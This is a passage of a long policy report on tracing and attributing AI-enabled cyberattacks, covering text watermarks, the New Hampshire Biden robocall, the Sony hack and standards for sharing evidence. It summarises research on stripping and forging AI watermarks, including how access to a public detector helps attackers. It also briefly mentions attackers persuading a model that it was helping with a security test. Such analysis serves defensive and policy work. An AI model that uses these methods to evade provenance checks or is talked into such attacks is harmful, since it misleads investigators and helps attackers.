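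Both results can be right, because the proof assumes an attacker with a reliable judge and enough time, and Harel-Canada and colleagues tested attackers who had neither. The judges in those tests were models from 2025 and earlier. Zhang and colleagues expected the proof's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and current models are much better at judging text.

The theorem also covers changes that preserve a text's quality but may alter its meaning. A student with a watermarked essay needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. A propagandist who wants to spread a particular false story can't accept changes to that story, so the proof is less of a threat to a watermark on that text. However, OpenAI's figure of 17 per cent suggests that an ordinary rewrite that keeps the story intact often defeats the detector.

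An attacker who already has an equally good model without a watermark has no reason to remove one, as Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Watermark removal is also a problem for images. EBU Spotlight, from the association of European public broadcasters, notes that internet users have built tools that they say can strip SynthID.

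### Forged marks

A forged watermark is a false flag, and it can be easier to create than forged malware. If somebody adds a 30-word death threat to the 200-word letter with 80 green words, about seven or eight of the new words would be green by chance, and *z* would fall only from 4.9 to about 4.6. The detector would still link the whole letter, including the threat, to the company whose model wrote the harmless part.

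*DualGuard* (2025) points out that more robust watermarks make it easier to wrongly attribute harmful text to a model, because a mark that survives editing also survives malicious additions. It proposes a scheme with two signals so that the detector can distinguish harmful text the model wrote from text someone inserted later.

Attackers can also imitate a watermark in text that the watermarked model never wrote. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained a small model on just 100 pairs of examples, and 62 per cent of its forgeries passed as genuine under one scheme. An earlier method reached 6 per cent with 10,000 examples. The 62 per cent rate applies only to that scheme, and SynthID may be easier or harder to forge.

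The company can defend itself by searching its logs. If Claude had written the letter, Anthropic might find the session, and a session containing the letter without the threat would be good evidence that someone added the threat afterward. But outsiders would have to trust the company's search, and the company has an interest in finding that somebody else wrote the threat. A C2PA record is much harder to forge than a watermark, because the forger would need the company's private key.

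A genuine watermark can mislead people too. Google's detector recognises pictures that its AI has edited as well as ones it has created. If someone asks an AI tool to brighten a real photograph of a massacre, the photograph may carry an AI watermark, and the government responsible for the killing can use that watermark to claim it is fake.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, describes how investigators found the person behind the call.

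The caller ID showed a number belonging to the family of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden. The former chair had nothing to do with the calls, so an investigator who trusted the number would have started by investigating a victim.

Pindrop, a voice analysis company, concluded that speech software from ElevenLabs had generated the recording. The analysts worked from the sound itself, so this was a model fingerprint. But many thousands of people could use that software, and the analysts could not tell from the sound who had written the script or paid for the calls.

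Investigators traced the calls through telephone records. Phone companies pass calls along a chain, and each records who handed it the call. By 31 January, the industry's official traceback group had identified Lingo Telecom as the company where a number of the calls had entered the network, and Lingo had named its customer, Life Corp. On 7 February, Life replied to a subpoena that a related company, Voice Broadcasting, had placed 9,581 calls for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer. Investigators had his name 17 days after the calls, using a method that would have worked equally well if a human impressionist had made the recording.

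E-mails and payment records showed that Kramer had sent a script to an acquaintance, who made the recording with ElevenLabs' software, and that Kramer's father had paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer admitted to investigators that he had written the script and deliberately chosen the number that appeared on people's phones.

The calls had passed through a system much like C2PA. American phone companies must use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for authenticating caller ID, under which the first company to carry a call vouches for the caller's number. The Record reports that, according to the FCC, Lingo wrongly gave the calls the highest level of attestation. The signature was genuine, but it vouched for a false number because Lingo had not checked its customer's right to use that number.

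On 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, which was illegal whatever the message contained. The AI voice mattered only as possible further evidence that he meant to cause harm. WBUR (2024) reports that Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half what the FCC first sought. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in 2025.

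Current marks might have helped with only part of the tracing. A phone call transmits sound, not a file, so a C2PA record would not have reached the voters. ElevenLabs has since adopted SynthID. If the calls had carried such a mark and it had survived the poor quality of a phone line, investigators could have identified the software without Pindrop's analysis. They would still have needed the phone companies, or ElevenLabs' account records, to reach the people involved. If a foreign state had been behind the calls, the investigation might have stopped at a company abroad that ignored the subpoena.

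### Labelling rules in the EU and China

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows companies how to comply. According to the Commission's summary, one section covers providers, who mark content and supply ways to detect it, and the other covers deployers, who label it for readers.

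Under the EU AI Act, deployers must label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the duty to label text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observes that a fully AI-written article can appear without a label, while a human-written e-mail that Claude proofread may carry a watermark that the Act does not require.

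China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Platforms that distribute content must check for these labels and warn users about material that appears to be AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

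A European investigator who finds Anthropic's mark learns which company to ask. A Chinese investigator who finds an intact hidden label also gets a reference number, which the provider may be able to match to an account. That makes it easier for the police to trace content, and for the government to find someone who used AI to satirize it. Like C2PA records, the Chinese metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot.

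### Malicious code and open-weight models

Watermarks are least useful for tracing the intrusions that most worry governments. A model has few free choices when it writes code, because most substitutions would break the program, and this leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic says the watermark may appear in comments and other places where the wording is arbitrary. An attacker can delete the comments, and compiling the code into the program that runs on the victim's machine removes them anyway. The commands an agent types during a break-in are shorter, so they leave even less room for a watermark.

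Open-weight models are a more basic problem. SynthID-Text and the green-list scheme add a watermark while the software is choosing each word, so someone who runs a model on their own machine can switch the watermark off. Researchers have also trained models to produce the watermark from their weights, without special software, but someone who has the weights can train the model further and may erase it.

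Voice and image models pose the same problem, because someone can run one at home that doesn't mark its output. If Kramer's acquaintance had done so, no company would have had an account record to hand over, but the telephone records would have identified Kramer just as quickly.

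## What is lost and gained by revealing detection methods

The FCC could describe in detail how it found Steve Kramer because it was already well known that phone companies keep records and that regulators can demand them. Many other techniques, sources and kinds of access that investigators use to detect attacks work only while the attacker is unaware of them. Revealing them helps outsiders check an accusation, but also shows attackers what to avoid.

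Kazakova and colleagues point out that a typical attribution report lists files, network addresses and domain names. The attackers can use these to work out which intrusion gave them away and how analysts connected it to other intrusions. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson use "incrimination benefits" for what an accuser gains by exposing a violation, and "adaptation costs" for what it loses when others adjust to the revealed information. Some governments consider those costs so high that they would rather accuse nobody than show how well they can intercept communications.

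### The accusation over Sony

In November 2014 attackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked the company's files. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It cited similarities with earlier North Korean attacks but, Time reported, said it could not share all its evidence without exposing sensitive sources and methods.

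Many security experts were unconvinced that North Korea was behind the Sony hack. Krebs on Security (2014) noted that the attackers had first asked for money and mentioned the film only after journalists had suggested it as a motive. Others suspected a Sony insider. Researchers at Taia Global, a security consultancy, took 20 phrases that are unusual in English and translated them word for word into four languages. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) reports that 15 matched Russian phrases and nine matched Korean ones. At least four must have matched both, so the test was weak evidence for either language.

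Even the doubters in that article conceded that the FBI might be keeping better evidence secret. Schneier on Security's *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* (2014) noted that the FBI had based its conclusion only "in part" on the published clues. *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?* (2014) argued that the agencies were right to hide their methods, but that their attribution might be wrong.

Robert Lee, an Air Force cyber officer, told FCW that the FBI should have published the unclassified analysis by Mandiant, the security firm Sony had hired. Lee objected that experts could not follow the FBI's reasoning, but he did not claim that somebody else was responsible.

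The FBI's director, James Comey, later said that the attackers had used internet addresses belonging to North Korea. According to Bitdefender, Comey wanted to show the public as much as possible about the "why" and the attackers as little as possible about the "how". The New York Times then reported, citing anonymous officials, that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks. The Daily Dot found that the report did little to satisfy sceptics, who still had no evidence to examine. The security writer Graham Cluley asked why an agency with such access had not warned Sony.

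The government lost more than it gained from that leak. North Korea learned that it should search its networks for American spies, while the doubters got only an unnamed official's word. In 2018, nearly four years after the attack, American prosecutors brought charges that described the group's organisation in detail. If much of the evidence for those charges came from ordinary police work, the government could have made a stronger public case without mentioning the NSA, but it would have had to wait until after December 2014.

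Neither the accusation nor the charges stopped the hackers. The same group robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released the WannaCry worm in 2017, according to Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020). Outsiders can't tell how much access the NSA lost.

### What exposed groups do next

The Columbia study, by graduate students at the university's school of international affairs, followed eight hacking groups through years of public reports, leaks and indictments. *Hide and Seek*, a conference talk by Dennesen and Siedlarz from the security firm FireEye, examined a similar question using the company's own data. The table combines some cases from both.

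| Group | What exposed it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 (Chinese military) | Mandiant report, 2013; US indictment, 2014 | Took 153 days to return to normal after the report; no recognisable activity after the indictment |
| APT10 (Chinese state security) | Report on its Cloud Hopper campaign, 2017; US indictment, 2018 | Paused for eight to ten weeks after the report; disappeared after the indictment |
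| APT34 (probably an Iranian proxy) | Leak that tied members to their online identities | Paused for eight to ten weeks |
| APT28 (Russian military intelligence) | US indictment, 2018 | Paused for about three months |
| APT29 (Russian intelligence) | Repeated reports | Carried on, sometimes more actively |
| FIN4 (criminals seeking stock-market information) | FireEye report, 2014 | Appeared to shut down |
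| APT3 | FireEye blog post, 2015 | Sent new phishing e-mails with altered code within a day |

Most of the groups carried on. FIN4 and the two Chinese groups appear to have stopped, although Columbia SIPA thinks the Chinese groups' staff and targets probably moved to other groups in China. It suggests that Beijing cared more about its reputation than Moscow or Pyongyang did.

Nobody can directly observe that a group has stopped. Many analysts thought APT29 had gone quiet until the security firm ESET reported in October 2019 that the group had been working throughout with new tools. Some of the pauses in the table may also be periods when analysts had lost sight of a group, which is the harm an investigator risks by publishing.

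Attackers often change no more than they have to. One piece of APT17's malware found its control server by reading an encoded address that the group had posted on a Microsoft website between two marker phrases. FireEye and Microsoft disrupted this in May 2015 and published the technique. By August, the group was using a new version with different markers, "lOve yOu 4 eveR" and the same phrase backwards. Defenders could not detect the new version by searching for the old markers, but anyone who understood the technique could look for the new ones.

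APT10 made a more damaging change after the Cloud Hopper report, making each new campaign harder to link to the last. TechRadar's *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* describes how the group replaced some of its malware and gave its campaigns different tools, targets and servers. BAE Systems, which worked on the report, told Dark Reading that thousands of published analyses had added to the shared knowledge attackers used to improve.

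Defenders also gained from the reports. Lockheed Martin saw an immediate drop in malicious activity on its networks after Mandiant exposed APT1, and other companies could search their records for the same traces. Columbia SIPA finds that public reports had less effect from about 2014, because hacking groups had begun to develop replacement tools continuously.

### Public watermark detectors

A company that lets anyone check for its watermark also lets attackers test their forgeries and edits. Someone who wants to disguise AI-written text can change a few words, submit the new version, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) estimates that a typical file of code has only 10 to 30 places to make such changes, so the attacker needs few attempts.

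*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describes how the music industry's Secure Digital Music Initiative put a detector online that behaved like the one in a music player. Attackers did not know how the detector worked, but they could often evade it by comparing what they submitted with its responses.

How much a detector helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) attacked watermarked texts averaging 360 tokens and tried to forge the watermark on human-written answers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against one common type of watermark when the detector was set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 unmarked texts.

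| What the attacker can see | Removing the mark by rewriting the text | Removing it by changing up to 10% of words | Forging it by changing up to 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| A yes or no answer | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

A detector that answered only yes or no helped attackers remove the watermark a little more often and with less damage to the text, but most rewriting worked without any detector. Access to the detector's scores made a much bigger difference to forgery, which hardly ever succeeded without them and worked about half the time with them. A detector that returns one overall score is nearly as risky as one that scores every token, because an attacker can delete a word and see how the score changes.

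Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland propose splitting the watermark between two keys, with each token following one key or the other at random. A company using this scheme publishes a detector for the first key and keeps the second key secret. Someone who uses the public detector to add or remove the watermark will mostly change the public half, so the company can check for tampering by looking for an imbalance between the halves.

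This worked only partly against careful attackers. Those who could see the public half's scores and stopped before the imbalance became obvious got up to 45 per cent of their forgeries past both of the company's tests. Nearly all of those forgeries fooled the public detector, so ordinary readers would believe them until the company said otherwise. Having the public detector give only a yes or no answer, rather than scores, would prevent most of this.

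Other researchers want marks that anyone can check but only the company can create. *DHMark* (2026) calls this public verifiability, and distinguishes it from public detection, in which anyone can run the test but may also learn enough to forge the mark. Digital signatures already work this way for files, but they are hard to adapt to text because people often edit text, and a signature normally fails if a single character changes. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme yet combines speed, public checking and resistance to editing.

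Companies let the public check media more freely than text. Developers can build OpenAI's checker for images and audio into their own software, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The EU's code of practice reserves text watermark detection for specialists, according to the law firm PLMJ. ArentFox Schiff objects in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the company with the key can run the test, so nobody can independently confirm the result.

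The EU code also requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists a shared service run by several companies among the options. Such a service would let a journalist check a suspicious text against every company's watermark at once, but an attacker could use it the same way. Limits on repeated queries would help, though an attacker with many accounts could get around them.

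### Prompts and account data

Publishing the indicators of compromise that critics wanted from Anthropic in 2025 would have done fairly little harm to detection, since attackers often replace their servers anyway. Model providers face a harder decision about whether to publish the records behind an attribution.

The prompts are more dangerous to publish. If an attacker persuaded a model that it was helping with a security test, others could copy the prompts that worked. Publishing account evidence also helps others avoid detection. Since Anthropic explained how it identified Moonshot, any company planning the same thing knows to keep its executives' details out of its requests. Full logs would also expose the owners of any stolen accounts the attackers used.

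A provider can often publish the type of evidence without the details. For example, it can say that payment records match without revealing the card number or the rule that found the match. This helps attackers less than publishing the details would, but it is much less convincing to sceptics.

### Which methods survive disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, is that everything about a system should be public except the key. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) applies it to watermarks. The canary protocol also follows it, since only the random draw of signals is secret.

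Detection methods that rely on a secret key can be published in a standard, where outsiders can look for mistakes in them. But a detector that anyone can query can undo the benefit of keeping the key secret, because each answer may reveal something about it. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) presents an image watermark designed to prevent this, with a proof that repeated queries reveal nothing about its long-term secret. The proof assumes, among other things, that the detector gives the same answer for a valid mark and a slightly altered one.

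Governments lose hidden access when they reveal it. If a government says it reads a group's messages through a hacked server, the group can stop using the server that afternoon. Revealing that information came from an informant may put that person in danger.

Most forensic clues are somewhere in between. Kaspersky's explanation of the forged Olympic Destroyer header showed future forgers which details have to agree, but making them agree takes work, and a forger may make a mistake elsewhere.

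### Ways to reveal part of the evidence

An accuser can publish a *technical annex* containing everything that is safe to release, as Lee wanted the FBI to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador showed the UN photographs taken by U-2 spy planes. The public learned only later that Washington and London were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, according to War on the Rocks. The photographs were convincing on their own, which is rare for evidence in cyber cases. An annex may contain only the weakest evidence, yet readers will judge the whole accusation by it.

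Investigators who identify a culprit through secret sources sometimes look for separate evidence they can publish, which Kazakova and colleagues call parallel construction. For example, they might identify a group through a wiretap, then look for malware and servers that link the same group to the attack. This isn't always possible. It can also lead to errors, because analysts who already know whom they are looking for may stop at the first match without testing alternatives.

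*Sharing with allies* gives the evidence to people who can question it but are unlikely to warn the attackers. However, each additional government is another place where it could leak. A joint accusation may also rest on a single investigation, and outsiders could not rule this out in the NotPetya case. Talking privately to the accused government avoids public embarrassment, and one essay in the volume by Levite and colleagues recommends regular meetings like those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1972 for incidents at sea. But if the accused government is responsible, it is the one from which the accuser most needs to hide its detection methods.

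A *trusted examiner* could study secret evidence and publish only a conclusion. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied this approach at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the governments that supplied the intelligence also gained influence over the agency's work, and secrecy conflicts with the openness expected of the agency. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise thinks that such sharing is risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control.

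The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to check whether a tip is true. An examiner of a cyberattack often could not do the same, because the decisive records are in the accused state's offices. The examiner would mostly judge material that the accuser had chosen.

With *sealed evidence*, a government writes down what it knows, publishes a hash of the file, and releases the file years later when the source no longer matters. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file has not changed. The government should add random text to the file before hashing it, or outsiders could guess the likely contents and test each guess against the hash. If the FBI had done this in December 2014, it could later have proved what it knew at the time. But publishing a hash would not convince anyone during the crisis, and a matching hash does not show that the document is true. A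 dishonest government could also seal several conflicting accounts and release only the one that later looked best, unless it had to register every hash in one place.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies it to watermarks. Suppose a company tells a court that the 200-word letter from the earlier example contains 80 green words. Without such a proof, it can show the judge its secret key, which may leak, or ask the judge to trust its count. With one, it breaks the count into small steps (hashing each word with the key, comparing the result with a threshold, and adding up) and proves that it did them all correctly without showing the court the key.

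The company must commit to its key in advance, because otherwise it could try keys until it could "find" a watermark in a letter its model never wrote. About one unmarked letter in 450,000 contains that many green words by chance, so this would take about 450,000 tries on average. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* adds that even a perfect proof gives a yes or no answer, which an attacker can use to test edits.

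These proofs suit calculations but help little with an intercepted phone call, where sceptics question whether the recording is real, not whether somebody processed it correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has secretly gained access to the server a foreign group uses to run AI agents against the country's water companies. The group attempts 20 attacks a year. The companies stop 12 of them with warnings based on this access, and would stop only five without it. Losing the access would mean seven more successful attacks a year, and the government expects it to last one more year if nobody reveals it.

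The accusing state wants allies to join in sanctions, which it thinks would prevent ten successful attacks over the following years. The allies will join only if they believe the accusation, and there is a 40 per cent chance of that if the state publishes no evidence. The table compares its other options with publishing no evidence.

| Option | Chance that allies believe it | Chance of losing the access | Attacks prevented by extra belief | Extra attacks from lost access | Net benefit |
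|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | 55% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.7 | +0.8 |
| Trusted examiner | 65% | 15% | 2.5 | 1.05 | +1.45 |
| Publish everything | 75% | 100% | 3.5 | 7 | −3.5 |

The annex raises belief in the accusation by 15 percentage points, which prevents an expected 1.5 of ten attacks. It also carries a 10 per cent chance of seven extra attacks, or 0.7 on average, so the net gain is 0.8 attacks prevented. Publishing everything makes the accusation most credible but is still the worst choice, because the government is certain to lose its access. The examiner is the best choice as long as the chance of a leak through the examiner stays below about 24 per cent. Above that, the annex is better.

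The estimate that sanctions would prevent ten attacks is the weakest figure. Most of the groups that Columbia SIPA studied carried on after exposure, and if sanctions prevented only three attacks, the government would do best to publish nothing. The intelligence agency would probably estimate the value of the access, and it has reasons to put that figure high.

If the group was going to replace its server within about two months anyway, the access would be worth so little that the government should publish everything.

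## What shared forensic standards would contain and who could run them

In the worked example, the government did best by showing its secret evidence to a trusted examiner. Nobody has set up such an examiner for cyberattacks. It would need rules about what evidence to request and how far to trust that evidence. Parts of those rules already exist in forensic manuals, data formats and incident-reporting laws, but most of these were written without AI agents in mind.

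### Collecting and keeping evidence

The basic guide to handling digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012. Investigators who follow it record everyone who handles a device, copy its disk before examining it, and compare hashes of the original and the copy to show that they are identical. They document each step so that another examiner can repeat the work. RFC 3227, an IETF guide from 2002, recommends collecting the evidence that disappears fastest first, such as saving a machine's memory before its disk.

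With an AI agent, some of the evidence that disappears fastest is on the operator's or provider's machines. A standard for AI-enabled incidents would have to add at least these items to what investigators normally collect:

- the full text the model received before each decision, and every tool call with its result;
- the exact model version and settings, in a form that investigators can run again;
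- the number of times the operator ran the same task, because a replay means little without it;
- a record of who approved which action, written by a component the agent doesn't control;
- the links between agents that started one another.

The EU's AI Act already includes some of these requirements. Providers must build high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed these duties from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a foreign government would most want to examine.

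Keeping records for six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found within eight weeks, but not for the slower cases in EuRepoC's data, where public attribution took 50 months or more. Companies could keep everything for years, but that would mean storing millions of people's private conversations in case investigators later needed one.

A preservation order is a cheaper solution. Under the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, member states can order a company to preserve specific data for up to 90 days at a time, and can ask each other to do so. China and Russia are not members. The UN's own cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, has a similar rule. China signed it there but the United States did not, and it takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. For now, American and Chinese investigators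 have no treaty procedure of this kind for getting a provider in the other country to save a session.

### Weighing evidence and stating confidence

Security firms exchange much of their data in STIX, a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. An analyst records the attackers, their malware and their victims as separate objects, then connects them with links such as "attributed-to". The analyst can give each object or link a confidence value from 0 to 100, and another organisation can attach an opinion that ranges from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Readers can therefore see when a second firm doubts a claim.

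STIX also has a conversion table in which low, medium and high confidence become 15, 50 and 85. This lets software compare reports from different firms, but readers may mistake the numbers for probabilities. Sophos's scale, for example, has no percentages, yet its "high confidence" would be converted to 85. The current version, STIX 2.1, has no standard object for an AI model or agent. Firms can define their own, but their definitions may not match.

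The larger gap is that STIX provides a way to record conclusions but no rules for reaching them. An analyst could enter three traces from one leaked toolkit as three independent pieces of evidence. A forensic standard would have to require analysts to state where each trace came from and whether others share its origin. It would also have to require them to list the rival explanations they tested, including a false flag and an accident, and to give a separate level of confidence for each of the four questions that make up "who did it?".

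The table shows how such a report on the Hugging Face intrusion might have looked at two dates.

| Question | 16 July, Hugging Face's evidence alone | 21 July, after the two companies had compared records |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | An autonomous agent system (high confidence); model unknown | OpenAI models (high) |
| Which operator ran it? | Unknown | OpenAI (high): it admits this, and both companies' records agree |
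| Who directed the operator? | Unknown; both an attack and an accident are possible | Nobody ordered the intrusion (moderate): this rests mainly on OpenAI's own records |
| Which state answers for it? | Unknown | No evidence that any state was involved |

The third entry for 16 July is the most useful, because Hugging Face assumed an attacker in its actual disclosure. A form with a compulsory line for accidents would at least have raised the possibility that the incident was one.

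Governments have agreed on very little about how to weigh evidence. Under the UN expert group's voluntary 2015 norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The norms don't specify how much evidence is enough.

### Notifying, exchanging and publishing

Reporting rules are much more developed. The table compares five of them.

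| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Operators of important services, to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report about a month later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national market regulators | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
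| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

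The EU duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems will have little effect before December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been legally required to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce that requirement in August 2026.

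The NIS2 early warning comes closest to what a government needs in a crisis. The victim must state, where applicable, whether a malicious act is suspected and whether the incident could affect other countries. Victims can do this within 24 hours because they only have to report a suspicion. The Chinese deadlines are shorter, but a hospital that has known about an intrusion for one hour can report little more than that it happened.

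None of the five rules in the table mainly serves to warn foreign victims. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline counted from OpenAI's internal record of the breach would have produced a report 24 days before the company wrote to Services Australia. Under the EU code, however, that report would have gone to Brussels, and someone there would have had to pass it on to Canberra.

The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025 to help compare incidents across countries. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. A regulator could use the framework to find out whether similar failures are happening elsewhere. It would help less in a dispute over responsibility, because it is meant to classify harms rather than prove who caused them.

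Investigators who exchange evidence also need to control where it goes next. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose four labels range from TLP:RED, for documents recipients may not pass on, to TLP:CLEAR, for documents anyone may share. The labels work because security teams want to keep receiving information, but a government that has just been accused has less reason to respect them.

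A publication standard could require an accuser to state its confidence on each question, name the type of evidence supporting each answer, and say what it is withholding and why. The White House's four-sentence statement on NotPetya would not have met this standard. Neither would the part of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 that linked the group to the Chinese state, although the evidence may have been good in both cases.

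### Proposals for a common body

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent organisation, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. Its technical experts would come from governments, industry, universities and civil society.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues) later that year, with funding from Microsoft. The report proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium with no government representatives. Companies and academics would investigate major incidents, mostly with data from victims who asked for help, and publish their findings for others to criticise.

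In *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (2020), the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined a third approach, in which states would create the body and choose whether to use it. They expected states with strong intelligence services to see little benefit in it. Weaker states might gain more, because an independent finding could help them win support for a joint response.

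*Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is mainly about how governments should reach and communicate their own conclusions about who was responsible. It asks them to consider the facts, the law and the political consequences, so it is closer to a code of conduct than to a plan for a new organisation.

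| Proposal | Who would take part | What evidence they would see | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical evidence from members and victims | Publish a finding that names a state |
| RAND | Companies and academics, without governments | Data from victims, companies and public sources | Publish a finding, with its confidence and reasoning |
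| Shany and Schmitt | Experts in a body that states create | What participating states and victims hand over | Give a finding that states could use to justify a response |
| UNIDIR | National governments | Their own evidence, and what others share | Each government decides for itself |

Nobody has built any of the three bodies. The governments with the best evidence least needed an examiner, who might have contradicted them. The United States insists that a state may judge the facts for itself, and a body that could overrule that judgment would weaken its position. Lu Chuanying, the Chinese scholar, wants an international body to handle attribution, but one that governments control together. He would be unlikely to accept RAND's version, in which many of the experts would probably come from American security firms. RAND's proposed consortium would also have had no power to make anyone hand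 over evidence, and no obvious source of funding that would leave it independent.

The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft and others, came closest to being an attribution body. It tracks attacks and helps victims such as charities, but its role is not to decide which state was responsible.

AI has changed the case for these proposals. Model providers now hold some of the best evidence, which makes a body of companies more useful than it was in 2017 but also creates a conflict of interest that RAND did not have to consider. If OpenAI had been a member in July 2026, the consortium would have been investigating agents belonging to one of its members. The consortium would need a rule that excludes the company concerned from the judgement but still requires it to supply its logs.

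### The chemical weapons investigators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an international body with the power to name a culprit. At first its inspectors could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint OPCW-UN body identified those responsible for attacks in Syria until 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and it then set up its Investigation and Identification Team.

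In its first report, in April 2020, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It later blamed the air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018 and the Islamic State group for one on Marea in 2015. The team could compare traces of sarin with what the OPCW knew about Syria's stockpile, which Syria had declared for destruction. To make a similar comparison, an investigator of an AI-enabled incident would need a reference copy of the model.

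Syria refused to cooperate and, like Russia, called the team illegitimate. The findings still led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after it missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria did not really cooperate with OPCW experts until its government fell in December 2024.

The conditions that helped the OPCW create its team would be hard to reproduce for cyber incidents. Nearly every state had already joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright, whereas governments regard much hacking as ordinary espionage. The OPCW also existed before the dispute over Syria, so a majority of its members could add the new task despite Russia's opposition. The UN's cyber negotiations work by consensus, so any state suspected of an attack could block a similar team.

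### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team of police and prosecutors. After Russia vetoed an international tribunal in 2015, the countries agreed to hold any trial in a Dutch court.

The investigators worked from the weapon to the people behind it, much as a cyber investigator works from malware to its makers. In 2016 they concluded that a Buk missile had been launched from a field held by pro-Russian fighters and that the launcher had come from Russia. In 2018 they traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, and the Dutch and Australian governments formally held Russia responsible the next day. In November 2022 the court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth.

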